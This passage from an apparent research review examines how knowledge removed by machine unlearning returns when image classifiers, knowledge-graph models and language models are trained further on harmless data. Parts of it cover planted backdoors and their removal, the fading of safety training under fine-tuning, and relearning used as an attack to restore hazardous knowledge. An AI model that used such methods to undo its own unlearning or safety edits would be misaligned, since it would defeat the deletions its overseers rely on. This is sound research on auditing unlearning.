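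Knowledge graph embedding models show how such errors arise. They store facts that link pairs of entities, and all the facts about an entity share its row of weights. To delete a fact, an unlearning method moves the rows of its two entities, which also damages true facts about them. Later training repairs those facts by moving the rows back, and this restores the deleted fact too. Fazel and colleagues traced the leakage they measured to these shared rows. A model retrained without the fact also uses its entities' rows to infer it, but those rows were never moved to delete the fact, so later training has no such change to reverse.

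The formula also shows which parts of an edit last. Along a direction of strength $k$, meaning one that moves the later examples' outputs strongly when $k$ is large, the share of the edit that survives is

$$\frac{s}{k+s}.$$

Fazel and colleagues set $s=1/(\eta T)$ for $T$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$. With $k=s=1$, half of the damage to the first weight remains, so the weights end at (0.5, 1) and the fact recovers to 1.5. Ten times as much training lowers $s$ to 0.1 and brings the fact to about 1.91. The fact cannot go past 2, because the rest of the edit changed the second weight, which the related task does not use. Using ten copies of the same example has a similar effect to more training, because it raises $k$ from 1 to 10.

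The survival formula approximates ordinary gradient descent. With $\eta T=1$ and very small steps, gradient descent would leave about 37% of the damage instead of the formula's 50%, and the fact would reach 1.63. Fazel and colleagues prove that the two versions fit the later data to within a factor of two of each other in every direction, provided the learning rate isn't too high. The formula also assumes that later training returns every affected output to its original value, including outputs that the edit improved, although ordinary training would not normally reverse an improvement. Some remedies still build on the formula by steering the edit into directions where more of it should survive.

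### From single outputs to tokens and backdoors

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, so its behaviour doesn't reduce to a single output. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) tracks the probability that a whole answer belongs to a chosen set, such as the set of safe answers. Its formula again multiplies overlaps by errors. The error at each token is the difference between the model's predicted distribution and the one in the training text, and the paper treats these two parts separately. The part from the training text, called the driving force, pulls the model towards the new answers. The part from the model's own predictions, called the rebound force, pushes against whatever kind of answer the model currently favours. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound force is stronger when those favoured answers are very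 alike.

To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to answer safely, using four datasets that ranged from a single fixed template to answers in varied styles. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. At the same level of safety, the models trained on narrower data lost it faster. If this carries over to unlearning, an edit that teaches a model one stock refusal would wear off sooner than one that teaches varied refusals.

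In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the score was close to its original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned. Like other tests of savings, this one retrains the model on the old material, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when the new data omit that material. Huang and colleagues suggest that their theory may explain benign relearning, but their experiments concern safety, misalignment and sentiment, not deleted facts. The results are consistent with the theory, but they could not compute its two forces in models of this size.

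In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask what an edit must do to remove a backdoor completely. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. A backdoored image classifier works normally until a trigger, such as a small pattern, appears in the image, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Zhu and colleagues treat the clean task, the backdoor and its removal as three tasks learned in sequence. They call removal complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a clean model on inputs with or without the trigger.

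In the tangent-kernel approximation, they derive a condition for coming close to this. The gradients of the examples used for unlearning must lie along the weight change that installed the backdoor, and training must move the weights in the opposite direction. The gradients must also be at right angles to the weight change that taught the clean task. In the two-weight example, the related task alone leads to (1, 0), and adding the fact changes the weights by (0, 2). Meeting the condition therefore means changing only the second weight, which is the edit that lasted. The fact's own gradient, (1, 1), meets neither requirement.

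The condition is harder to meet in practice. The defender does not have the clean model, so they don't know which direction installed the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that clean and backdoor tasks are not always at right angles. Where they overlap, no edit can satisfy both requirements exactly. Matching outputs on the clean and poisoned inputs also doesn't guarantee a match on the inputs the owner trains on later, and in the linear model, a difference on those later inputs causes leakage.

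### Predicting the change before training

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, tested the kernel formula directly, though on ordinary forgetting rather than unlearning. Before training a network on a second task, they computed how that training would change its outputs on the first. They then trained the network and compared the predicted and actual changes. On standard benchmarks of handwritten digits and small photographs, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.99, where 1 means the changes have the same direction, regardless of their size.

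The formula is exact when only a final linear layer is trained, because the output is then linear in the trained weights. In that setting, Hidekel and Raviv found that the formula held to within numerical precision on large pretrained image models. When all the weights can change, it is only a local approximation.

They also found that between one and six patterns of change across the old examples accounted for 50–90% of the total change. To test whether these patterns mattered, they penalised changes along ten of them while a network learned five tasks involving digits in sequence. Forgetting fell from 99.6 to 11.3 percentage points, even though changes outside the ten patterns were about as large as before. The same formula describes an unlearned model that trains on new data. If a few patterns also account for most of the change in that model, deleted facts should tend to return in groups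 that share a pattern, and a test on a few of those facts could miss a group that is returning.

### Where the linear picture fails

The kernel formula treats gradients as fixed, but in a deep network they change as the weights move. The approximation works best for short training at a low learning rate, but a model's owner may train for much longer. Fazel and colleagues found that a linear estimate of a fact's new score was unreliable because the predicted weight changes were too large relative to the terms that make up the score. They therefore recompute the score in full after the predicted change, and judge the method by how well it ranks facts by recovery, not by the amount of recovery it predicts. Huang and colleagues assume that the kernel stays relatively stable, which earlier work supports for short fine-tuning runs, but they do not claim that this holds at industrial scale.

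Changing gradients also complicate the comparison with a retrained reference. In the two-weight model, the unlearned model and the reference have the same features, so any difference in how they change during later training comes from their errors. Two deep networks with different weights have different gradients, so they can make identical errors on the later data and still change by different amounts on the forgotten fact.

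The optimizer also affects how much of the fact returns. Most large models train with Adam or a similar method, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Suppose the related task has features (1, 0.1) and a correct output of 1.2, which the original weights (1, 2) produce. Starting from the edited weights (0, 1), plain gradient descent moves mainly the first weight, and the fact recovers to about 2.2. Adam moves both weights by the same amount because of its rescaling, so it reaches an exact fit at (1, 2) and the fact returns in full. The projection argument doesn't apply to Adam, which does not go to the nearest point that fits the data, and here it would have underestimated the return.

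The projection argument predicts movement towards the original weights because those weights fit the later data. But a pretrained language model has been through several stages of training, and other researchers have found that later fine-tuning can push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. This would help a model recover a fact it learned in pretraining, but hinder recovery of a fact it learned in a short fine-tuning run just before the deletion. Experiments in which researchers teach a model invented facts and then delete them could therefore produce different results from experiments on knowledge from pretraining, even with the same edit and the same later data.

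## Image classifiers and knowledge graphs tested against retrained models

The linear theory predicts that erased knowledge will return when later training repairs the damage an edit did to related material. It does not predict how much returns in a real network, or how much a reference model trained without the deleted data would have gained as well. Small image classifiers and knowledge graph embedding models are quick enough to train that researchers can build this reference and measure leakage directly. One of the classifiers below takes about three hours to train on a single graphics card, and one of the graph models takes four minutes.

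Scoring is also simple. A photograph has one correct label, and a fact in a graph either appears near the top of the model's ranking or doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether a loosely worded answer shows knowledge of the deleted material.

### Training on the remaining photographs restores the deleted ones

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training made 300 passes over all 50,000 training images. The forget set was the 500 airplane images that are hardest for networks to label correctly without having trained on them. The other 4,500 airplanes stayed in the retain set.

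The researchers compared about ten existing unlearning methods, running each for 100 passes. These included SCRUB and NegGrad+, which alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Random relabelling gave every deleted image a new arbitrary label at each training step. Circuit Breakers, a method designed for language models, pushed the network's inner activations on the deleted images away from those of the original model. Several other methods shrank or deleted weights, then repaired the network using the retain set.

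Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the unlearned models and a retrained reference on the retain set alone, for ten passes at a low learning rate. Before this step, several methods had reduced accuracy on the deleted images to about 50%, close to the reference. Afterwards, the models unlearned with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling classified nearly all the deleted images correctly. The reference's accuracy started just below 50% and barely changed. Leakage was therefore about 50 percentage points, almost all the accuracy that unlearning had removed.

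All the deleted images in this test were airplanes, so a model could also have improved by answering "airplane" more often. A second experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Its forget set contained 500 hard images from all ten classes, so giving any one answer more often could not raise accuracy on all of them. The reference model's accuracy stayed very low, while many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100%.

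Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network, ResNet-34, and on two other image collections. On Imagenette, which has larger photographs, SCRUB's accuracy on the deleted images rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the reference's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. Leakage was about 12 points, but SCRUB's accuracy was already 18 points above the reference's before the later training, so incomplete forgetting at release accounted for more of the final gap than the return did.

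Less of the deleted knowledge returned with some methods, generally those that had moved the weights further from their original values. One of them, called Catastrophic Forgetting, continues training on the retain set while shrinking the weights. After 30 passes, accuracy on the deleted images was 77.8%, and later training raised it to 93.6%. After 100 passes, it was 41.8%, and later training raised it to 66.1%. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 88.2% to 92.8% at the same time. The later training also used the retain set and differed mainly in not shrinking the weights. This fits the linear account, in which knowledge returns as a side effect of repairing other damage. The 100 passes of unlearning took about 2.5 hours, nearly as long as training from scratch.

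A standard privacy test did not predict the return. A membership inference attack uses a model's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in its training data, and random guessing is right half the time. The attack was right 51.6% of the time on SCRUB's model and 52.2% on the reference. By this test, SCRUB had removed knowledge of the images as thoroughly as retraining would have. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version of the attack, so a stronger one might have detected a difference.

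They ran each experiment once and justified this by the size of the differences. A 50-point jump that recurs across networks and datasets is unlikely to be due to chance, but single runs are weaker evidence for ranking methods that had similar results.

### Why the deleted images have to be unusual

The results depend on deleting images that are hard to classify. If the forget set instead contains a clear photograph of an airliner against a blue sky, a network trained without it will still label it correctly, because the retain set has many similar photographs. Unlearning this photograph should therefore not lower the network's accuracy on it, so there is no lost accuracy for later training to restore.

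Siddiqui and colleagues confirmed this with typical airplane images. The retrained reference model labelled essentially all of them correctly before any later training, and the unlearned models ended up at the same level. The result was nearly the same for 500 airplanes chosen at random, because most images in a class are typical. Some methods, such as random relabelling, pushed accuracy on typical images far below the reference. When such a model's accuracy later recovers, its measured leakage is positive even though its accuracy is only returning to the reference level.

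A network mostly has to memorise the label of an unusual image, such as an airplane at an odd angle with half of it out of the frame, because other airplanes are little help with it. If a model that has unlearned such an image labels it correctly after training on other images, the knowledge very probably came from traces of the original training. These images also matter most for privacy, since a correct answer on them is evidence that the model once trained on them.

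The near-complete return therefore applies to memorised images, which are a minority of any class. For the rest, accuracy cannot show whether unlearning worked, because the model can learn the right answer from other images. A finer measure, such as the model's confidence in each answer, might reveal a difference between the unlearned model and the reference.

### Old training images restore more than new ones

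The retain set is the most likely source of later training data, since the owner already has it, but the original model had also learned from it. To see whether this matters, Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the model that SCRUB had produced on CIFAR-10's test images, which come from the same source but were new to the model. The model still recovered knowledge of the deleted images, though somewhat less than it did with the retain set. Compressed, lower-quality copies of the test images also restored less than the retain set did. The differences narrowed when the researchers mixed some of the deleted images into the later training, presumably because those images had a stronger effect than the rest of the data.

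The geometry of the linear model suggests a reason for the difference. The original weights fit the retain set almost perfectly, so training on it again draws an edited model back towards them. The original model got some of the test images wrong, and learning those pulls the weights in other directions as well. Siddiqui and colleagues also compare their result with anticipatory recovery, in which language models regained a document while training on the documents that usually appeared near it. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training. The test set has 10,000 images and the retain set 49,500, so ten passes through the test set involve about a fifth as much.

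Refreshing a model with archived training data therefore seems riskier than refreshing it with new images. But new images also carried a risk, and in this experiment they came from the same ten classes as the old ones. The study does not show what would happen if the later task were entirely different, such as telling dog breeds apart.

### Deleted classes and a reference that recovers too

The reference model barely improved in the airplane experiment, so almost all the recovery counted as leakage. Leakage is harder to calculate when someone deletes an entire class. A network that has never trained on cats scores 0% on them, but its general features may still distinguish cats from other classes, and a little further training could connect those features to the missing label.

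Unlearned networks often keep such features too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Relearning with Perception Revising Unlearning*, report that a network may recognize a deleted class again when its owner updates it on the remaining classes. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) describes unlearned models whose internal features stay close to those of the original. But these features indicate incomplete unlearning only to the extent that a network trained without the class lacks them.

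Dehghani and colleagues ran the same audit on ten unlearning methods and a retrained reference model. The audit freezes the whole network except the last layer, which turns a list of feature values into a label, and trains that layer without images. It first generates random lists of feature values and records how the last layer labels each one. The lists labeled most confidently keep their labels, while the least confident ones, which lie near the boundaries between classes, get the label of the deleted class. The last layer then trains on both groups, and the experimenters test the network on real photographs of the deleted class.

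The audit differs from ordinary later training because it gives the network information that a class is missing and roughly where to look for it. Its results are therefore useful mainly when compared with the reference's. On CIFAR-10, the reference's accuracy on the missing class rose from 0% to an average of 33%, although it had not been trained on any examples of that class. It reached 47% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 39% on TinyImageNet, which has 200. One reason is that real images from a missing class tend to get low-confidence labels, so once the last layer learns to assign uncertain cases to the missing class, it is often right.

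Subtracting the reference's recovery from each method's own recovery gives the average leakage in percentage points, shown here for seven of the ten methods:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the reference | 33 | 47 | 39 |
| Leakage: Bad Teacher | +62 | +50 | +1 |
| Leakage: DELETE | +62 | +15 | −6 |
| Leakage: Random Label | +26 | +33 | +9 |
| Leakage: SalUn | +40 | −11 | −17 |
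| Leakage: SCRUB | 0 | +27 | −4 |
| Leakage: NegGrad+ | −10 | +22 | −10 |
| Leakage: Finetune | −1 | −13 | −2 |

Finetune only continues training on the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the deleted class rose from 0% to 32%, but a model that had never seen the class did just as well. Without that reference, the rise would look like a failure to forget.

Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an incompetent model on the deleted class, and under the audit, accuracy on that class recovered almost completely on CIFAR-10. For one class it rose from 0% to 99.8%, compared with only 11% for NegGrad+. In a plot of the features, the deleted images formed a tight cluster after Bad Teacher but were scattered after NegGrad+. Bad Teacher may have helped create the cluster, since it trains on the deleted images as a group. Even so, the released model separates the class better than a retrained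 one does, which unlearning was supposed to prevent.

Bad Teacher and Random Label leaked on all three datasets and Finetune on none, while results for the other seven methods depended on the dataset. The study's headline figures look worse than these averages. Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery and any loss of accuracy on the remaining classes into one score, subtract the reference's score for the same class, and report the largest excess for each method. By that measure, all ten methods exceed the reference on all three datasets, whereas on average only two do so on TinyImageNet. The largest excess is the right figure for judging the worst case, but it does not show that the methods leave more of most deleted classes behind than retraining would.

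The result also depends on the audit. Dehghani and colleagues ran a second one from *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, which uses five real images of the deleted class to rebuild that class's part of the last layer. On TinyImageNet, the reference averaged 4% under this audit, and all ten methods regained at least 30 points more. SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the deleted class, leaks −17 points under the first audit and +54 under the second. The second audit gives the network some of the forgotten content, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of harmless data. But it shows that a reassuring result under one kind of later training may not hold under another.

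Results were erratic when the experimenters deleted several classes at once. The audit then has to guess which missing class each uncertain case belongs to. On CIFAR-100, it recovered nothing from the retrained reference model with either five or ten classes missing. For DELETE, recovery was zero with five classes missing and 16.5% with ten. Dehghani and colleagues call this version of the audit more fragile and warn against concluding from the difference that larger deletions are weaker. The audit also retrains only the last layer, so it can miss traces of the deleted classes deeper in the network.

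### Deleted facts in a growing knowledge graph

Neither image study tests later training on new, true information about the same things, which is common in practice. Fazel and colleagues tested this on knowledge graphs, which store each fact as two entities and a relation between them, such as a film, "directed by" and a person. Search and recommendation systems use models of these graphs, and their owners keep training the models as new facts arrive.

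The experiments used two public graphs, FB15k-237 (14,541 entities and 237 relations) and CoDEx-L (77,951 entities and 69 relations). On each graph, Fazel and colleagues trained three kinds of embedding model, which represent every entity and relation as a vector, or list of numbers. The simplest, TransE, learns vectors so that adding the relation's vector to the first entity's gives a result close to the second entity's. The closer the result, the higher the model scores the fact. TransH and RotatE also score facts, but use different geometry.

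They then deleted 10% of the training facts with two existing unlearning methods. GraphDPO trains the model to prefer alternatives to the deleted facts, and ZeroFisher estimates how the deleted facts influenced nearby vectors and adjusts those vectors. After the deletion, they trained the model further with the normal procedure on true facts, some old and some new to the model, but none of the deleted ones. They gave the reference model the same further training.

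The experimenters score a model by where it ranks the true answer among the candidates. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the true answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all the facts tested. For three facts with those ranks, it is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. MRR is much more sensitive to changes near the top of the list than further down. A fact that climbs from 1,000th to 100th place adds only 0.009 to the sum, so a deleted fact can rise a long way in the ranking with little effect on the score.

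Fazel and colleagues report leakage both in mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and as a percentage of the erased knowledge. They calculate the erased knowledge as the original model's score on the deleted facts minus the reference model's score before later training.

| Graph and model | GraphDPO leakage | Share of erased knowledge | ZeroFisher leakage | Share of erased knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.044 | 76.1% | 0.074 | 129.0% |
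| FB15k-237, TransH | 0.039 | 134.2% | 0.069 | 234.0% |
| FB15k-237, RotatE | 0.064 | 62.7% | 0.086 | 83.8% |
| CoDEx-L, TransE | 0.052 | 31.3% | 0.108 | 64.5% |
| CoDEx-L, TransH | 0.062 | 39.4% | 0.144 | 91.3% |
| CoDEx-L, RotatE | 0.100 | 53.7% | 0.133 | 71.3% |

Both methods leaked in every combination. The first row shows GraphDPO's leak most clearly. At release, its model ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the reference did, so an inspection at that point would have found little wrong. Later training on true facts restored about three quarters of what the deletion should have removed, beyond what the reference regained.

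A share can exceed 100% without the model ending up knowing the deleted facts better than the original did. If an edit pushes the facts well below the reference's level, the model can regain that extra loss as well as the erased knowledge. The shares also depend heavily on how much there was to erase. Dividing leakage by its share gives erased knowledge of only about 0.03 for TransH on FB15k-237, against 0.17 for TransE on CoDEx-L. ZeroFisher leaked more on CoDEx-L (0.108) than on FB15k-237 (0.069), yet its share there is much smaller. The shares are therefore useful for comparing the two methods within a row, but less so for comparing graphs or models.

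There can be so little to erase because facts in a graph help predict one another. Suppose someone deletes the fact that an actor appeared in a sequel. The graph may still link the actor to the first film, and both films to the same director. A model trained without the deleted fact can use these links to rank it fairly high, and training on more facts about the same people can raise its rank further. In the experiments, the reference model partly recovered the deleted facts this way.

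Most of the leakage came through the entity vectors that deleted and true facts share. Fazel and colleagues found that relation vectors contributed little, even though all facts with the same relation share one. A simplified TransE that uses positions on a line instead of vectors shows how an entity vector brings a fact back. In this example, a person is at 0. The deleted fact has a relation of 2 and a second entity at 2, and a true fact about the same person has a relation of 5 and a second entity at 5, so both fit exactly. Deleting the first fact moves the person to −1, and both facts then miss by 1.

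Later training on the true fact has to close that fact's gap. If it moves only the person, the person returns to 0 and the deleted fact fits exactly again. If it moves the person and the second entity by equal amounts, the person ends at −0.5 and half of the deleted fact's fit returns.

The scores on retained facts support this explanation, because both existing methods had disturbed true facts around the deleted entities to forget the deleted ones. Fazel and colleagues designed a method to anticipate later training, and it disturbed those facts less and leaked less. When the experimenters made the two existing methods forget more deeply, both leaked a larger share, so deeper forgetting at release did not make the deletion last.

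All these figures describe bad cases among the schedules tested, because for each method the experimenters tried 48 versions of later training, chose the one with the most leakage and measured it at its peak. They chose the version using one half of a sample of 1,000 deleted facts and measured leakage on the other half, which limits the effect of luck. Every figure in the table is an average over seven runs. In a separate set of three runs, GraphDPO's share in the first row was 82% instead of 76%. An owner with a milder schedule should expect less leakage, though the main results do not show how much less. Deleting a tenth of a graph is also a very large request, and deleting a single fact may give a different result.

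### What the small models leave open

For a large language model, the retrained reference model is expensive to train and also harder to define. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the forget set is a list of 500 images, and removing them from the training data removes everything the network could have memorised about them. A fact about a public figure, however, may appear in thousands of documents in different words. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that it is hard to identify every training example that taught such a fact, or to separate what a model should forget from what it may keep. If some of those documents stay in the retain set, a retrained model will learn the fact from them, so an unlearned model that recovers it has not necessarily failed.

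The image networks also had an unusually good chance to memorise their training data, because they trained on each photograph 300 times, whereas a language model may train on a particular document only a few times during pretraining. Less repetition could leave weaker traces, although a fact that appears in many documents is still repeated. Siddiqui and colleagues also retrained the networks on their original training images, but the owner of a language model more often fine-tunes it on something new, such as instructions or customer records. Retraining on new test images restored somewhat less than retraining on old ones, and most fine-tuning data for a language model has even less in common with what the model learned first.

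Knowledge graph models are also unusual in giving each entity its own vector, so every fact about a person depends on one known set of numbers. A language model spreads what it knows about a person across weights that it also uses for other subjects. Later training on a wider range of data could therefore disturb or restore a fact, and it would be harder to tell in advance which new data are risky.

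Unlearning may also be easier to undo in large models. Other researchers have found that quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, can by itself bring back knowledge that a language model had unlearned. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their image networks. Accuracy on the deleted images stayed the same until the weights were down to about eight bits, when the networks stopped working. They suggest that unlearning changes each weight in a very large model so little that rounding can return it to its old value. If so, a large model might also need less later training than these small networks did to regain what it had lost, but the experiments on image networks cannot test that.

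## Language models fine-tuned on harmless data after unlearning

Retraining a large language model without the unlearned data, to use as a reference, is usually too expensive. If researchers added the knowledge themselves by fine-tuning a model on new text, they can instead make the model unlearn that text and compare it with a copy that was never fine-tuned on it. No such copy exists for knowledge from pretraining, so researchers have to pick facts that the later training data could not reveal.

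### A deleted passage returns

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "benign relearning". In one test, they fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7b on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it could recite them. They then made it unlearn the paragraphs and fine-tuned it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. GPT-4 had written these facts, and they contained no text from the excerpt.

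To test recall, they took 15 passages of 80 words, gave the model the first half of each, and compared its continuations with the actual second halves. They scored the match with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. The original model scored 0.84.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After training on general facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
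| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| KL minimisation | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

(Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. KL minimisation combines it with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on a retain set.)

A control model that had never memorised the excerpt scored 0.14 both before and after training on the same facts, so learning the facts did not teach the model any of the wording. Leakage after gradient ascent was therefore 0.59, or about 85% of what there was to erase. Leakage after NPO was higher, at 0.69, partly because NPO had pushed the model below the control's score. The NPO model still finished closer to the control, with a gap of 0.58 compared with 0.64 for gradient ascent.

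Gradient ascent had badly damaged the model. In one sample, the model was given half a sentence about letters from Ron and Hermione and repeated the fragment "Hed" over and over. After training on the general facts, it completed the sentence word for word. Gradient ascent had apparently broken the model's ability to write about these characters at all, and the passage came back when later training repaired that ability. Some prompts still failed, and the test used only one excerpt.

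Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each token of the deleted text less likely but leaves the links between tokens in place. To illustrate this, they had Llama-2-7b memorise lists of first names, some with "Mark" straight after "Anthony", and then unlearn them until it never produced that pair. They next trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that it did not see "Mark" again. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after seven training steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When the lists had contained the pair once, the model never produced it again. A model that had not learned the lists did not produce the pair after the same training.

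Hu and colleagues present such fine-tuning as a deliberate attack, and several studies report that hazardous knowledge can also return this way.

### Facts that cannot be guessed from one another

General facts about Harry Potter are related to a passage from one of the books, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, looked for facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years in which unrelated 20th-century events happened. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn 785 such facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157.

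The design resembles Hinton and Plaut's 1987 experiment, in which a network retrained on some of its old associations also recovered others. The 628 training facts came from the forget set, so this is not quite a test of harmless data, and an owner who meant to honour a deletion would not train on them. But if the facts are independent, any of the other 157 that the model recovers must have remained in its weights.

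Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, training the model on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts a middle layer's activations on the deleted text. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out questions close to its original level with all three methods. Much stronger unlearning did not prevent this. In one test, RMU had reduced accuracy on unrelated knowledge to 25%, the level of guessing, and retraining still recovered the dates.

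They summarise the results with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, this rate was at least 88%. The rate divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after retraining, so it can be higher than the share of lost accuracy that the unlearned model regained. Suppose the original model scores 80% after retraining, and the unlearned model scores 40% at release and 70.4% after retraining. The recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained only 30.4 of the 40 points it lost, or 76%. The rate also stays well above zero even for a model that guesses at random. Each question has four possible answers, so such a model gets about 25% right, which in this example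 gives a recovery rate of 31%.

The date questions have no reference model, because nobody has trained Llama 3 without those dates. A model with some knowledge of history can rule out implausible years, and practice on 628 similar questions could make it better at doing so. The evidence is weaker still for MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that the researchers also used. They retrained the model on four groups of subjects and tested it on a fifth. Answering exam questions takes reasoning and reading as well as facts, so part of the rise in scores could come from recovering a general skill that unlearning had damaged.

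### Topic or sentence form

Later training data might bring back more deleted knowledge when their topic is closer to it. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), some of whom also created the Harry Potter test, built a benchmark called BLUR that ranks later training data by this closeness. For deleted Harry Potter trivia, the near topic was Harry himself and the middle topic was wizards and magic. For deleted facts about 200 famous people, the near topic was films and celebrities and the middle topic was car brands. The most distant data in both cases were 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like filler text. The scores below measure how much of the original model's answers each model reproduced.

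| Deleted material and method | After unlearning | Near topic | Middle topic | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Famous people, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

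Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text closer to the unlearned topic restores more knowledge. The Harry Potter rows fit this well, but the rows for famous people fit much less well. Text about car brands restored nearly as much knowledge about celebrities as text about films did, and slightly more after unlearning with NPO. The closely related text about Harry gives his date of birth, and one of the test questions asks for his birthday, so at least one of the 200 answers was restated in the fine-tuning text rather than recovered.

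Yoon and colleagues found two further problems with the ranking. BLUR trains for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets get more training steps. The ranking can also depend on when during training the model is tested. When the researchers used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best score from each run, the near topics lost most of their advantage. For Harry Potter, even the filler restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry did.

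Filler seems unlikely to revive facts about Harry Potter in particular. Some of what it restores may be the general wording of an answer, which ROUGE-L counts as much as the facts. If the original model answers "The wizarding bank is called Gringotts" and the retrained one answers "The wizarding bank is called Hogwarts", five of the six words match and the score is 0.83.

To separate topic from form, Yoon and colleagues turned to TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on all of it and then made the model unlearn ten authors. The test questions ask for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth, and only the exact name counts. The researchers then compared two kinds of later training data:

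- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they won;
- questions with the same form as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in...") about authors the model was meant to keep.

They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits that turn one text into the other, dividing by the length of the longer text, and subtracting the result from 1. BOOK and BACK differ by two edits out of four letters, so their similarity is 0.5. Questions about the same authors had an average similarity of 0.23 to the test questions, and questions with the same form averaged 0.45. Lorem Ipsum scores 0.18 against the Harry Potter questions, so 0.23 is not far above what unrelated text would get.

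Deleted names returned mainly when the new training questions had the same form as the deleted ones. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored no names, while a few steps of training on other authors' names brought deleted names back. In the run with the most detailed figures, training on questions of the same form restored 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47, while training on questions about the same authors restored none. NPO and SCRUB showed the same pattern. SCRUB had deleted the names soonest, and all of them came back. With only ten deleted authors, each name accounts for roughly ten percentage points, but the difference between the two kinds of training is much larger.

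All of this recovery counts as leakage, because a model trained without data on the ten authors produced none of the names when Yoon and colleagues gave it the same later training with either dataset. Most language-model studies leave out this check.

The result is less clear on whether the topic of the fine-tuning data matters. The questions about the same authors came from the forget set and contained the names that were the answers to the test, including that of the author from Kuwait City mentioned earlier. Yet after training on these questions, neither the unlearned model nor the retrained one could name him from his birthplace. Other research has found that a language model that learns a fact in one direction often cannot use it in the other. Material about the right person is therefore not enough when it runs in the wrong direction, but other material on the topic might work better.

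Hu and colleagues recovered deleted facts about TOFU authors by training on other data about the same authors. They trained an unlearned copy of a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on material that mentioned only one book by each author, then asked it for the others. The unlearned model named a missing book for up to 40% of the authors, while a model trained only on this material named none. The shared topic helped here, perhaps because the later training data and the test both concerned book titles.

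The experiment with lists of names comes closest to varying topic and form separately. It trained the unlearned model on different texts and counted how often the model produced "Anthony Mark" again. English lists that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair every time. English lists of women's names, which share only the form, restored it in 20% of tests. Japanese text that ended in "Anthony", which shares only the name, restored it in 9%, no more than gibberish did.

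This may also explain why so much knowledge returned in Deeb and Roger's experiment. Their 628 retraining questions had the same multiple-choice form as the 157 test questions, and the model had unlearned both sets together. The experiment shows that the knowledge survived unlearning, but not which kind of similarity brought it back.

### Suppressed openings and surviving names

An answer in TOFU usually starts with a stock opening, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

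$$p(\text{answer})=p(\text{opening})\times p(\text{name}\mid\text{opening}).$$

Unlearning can make this product tiny by reducing either factor. Suppose both factors start at 0.9, so the answer has a probability of 0.81. If an edit cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the probability falls to 0.0009. Training on other authors' names can then raise the first factor back to 0.9, which makes the deleted name likely again even though the later data never mentioned that author.

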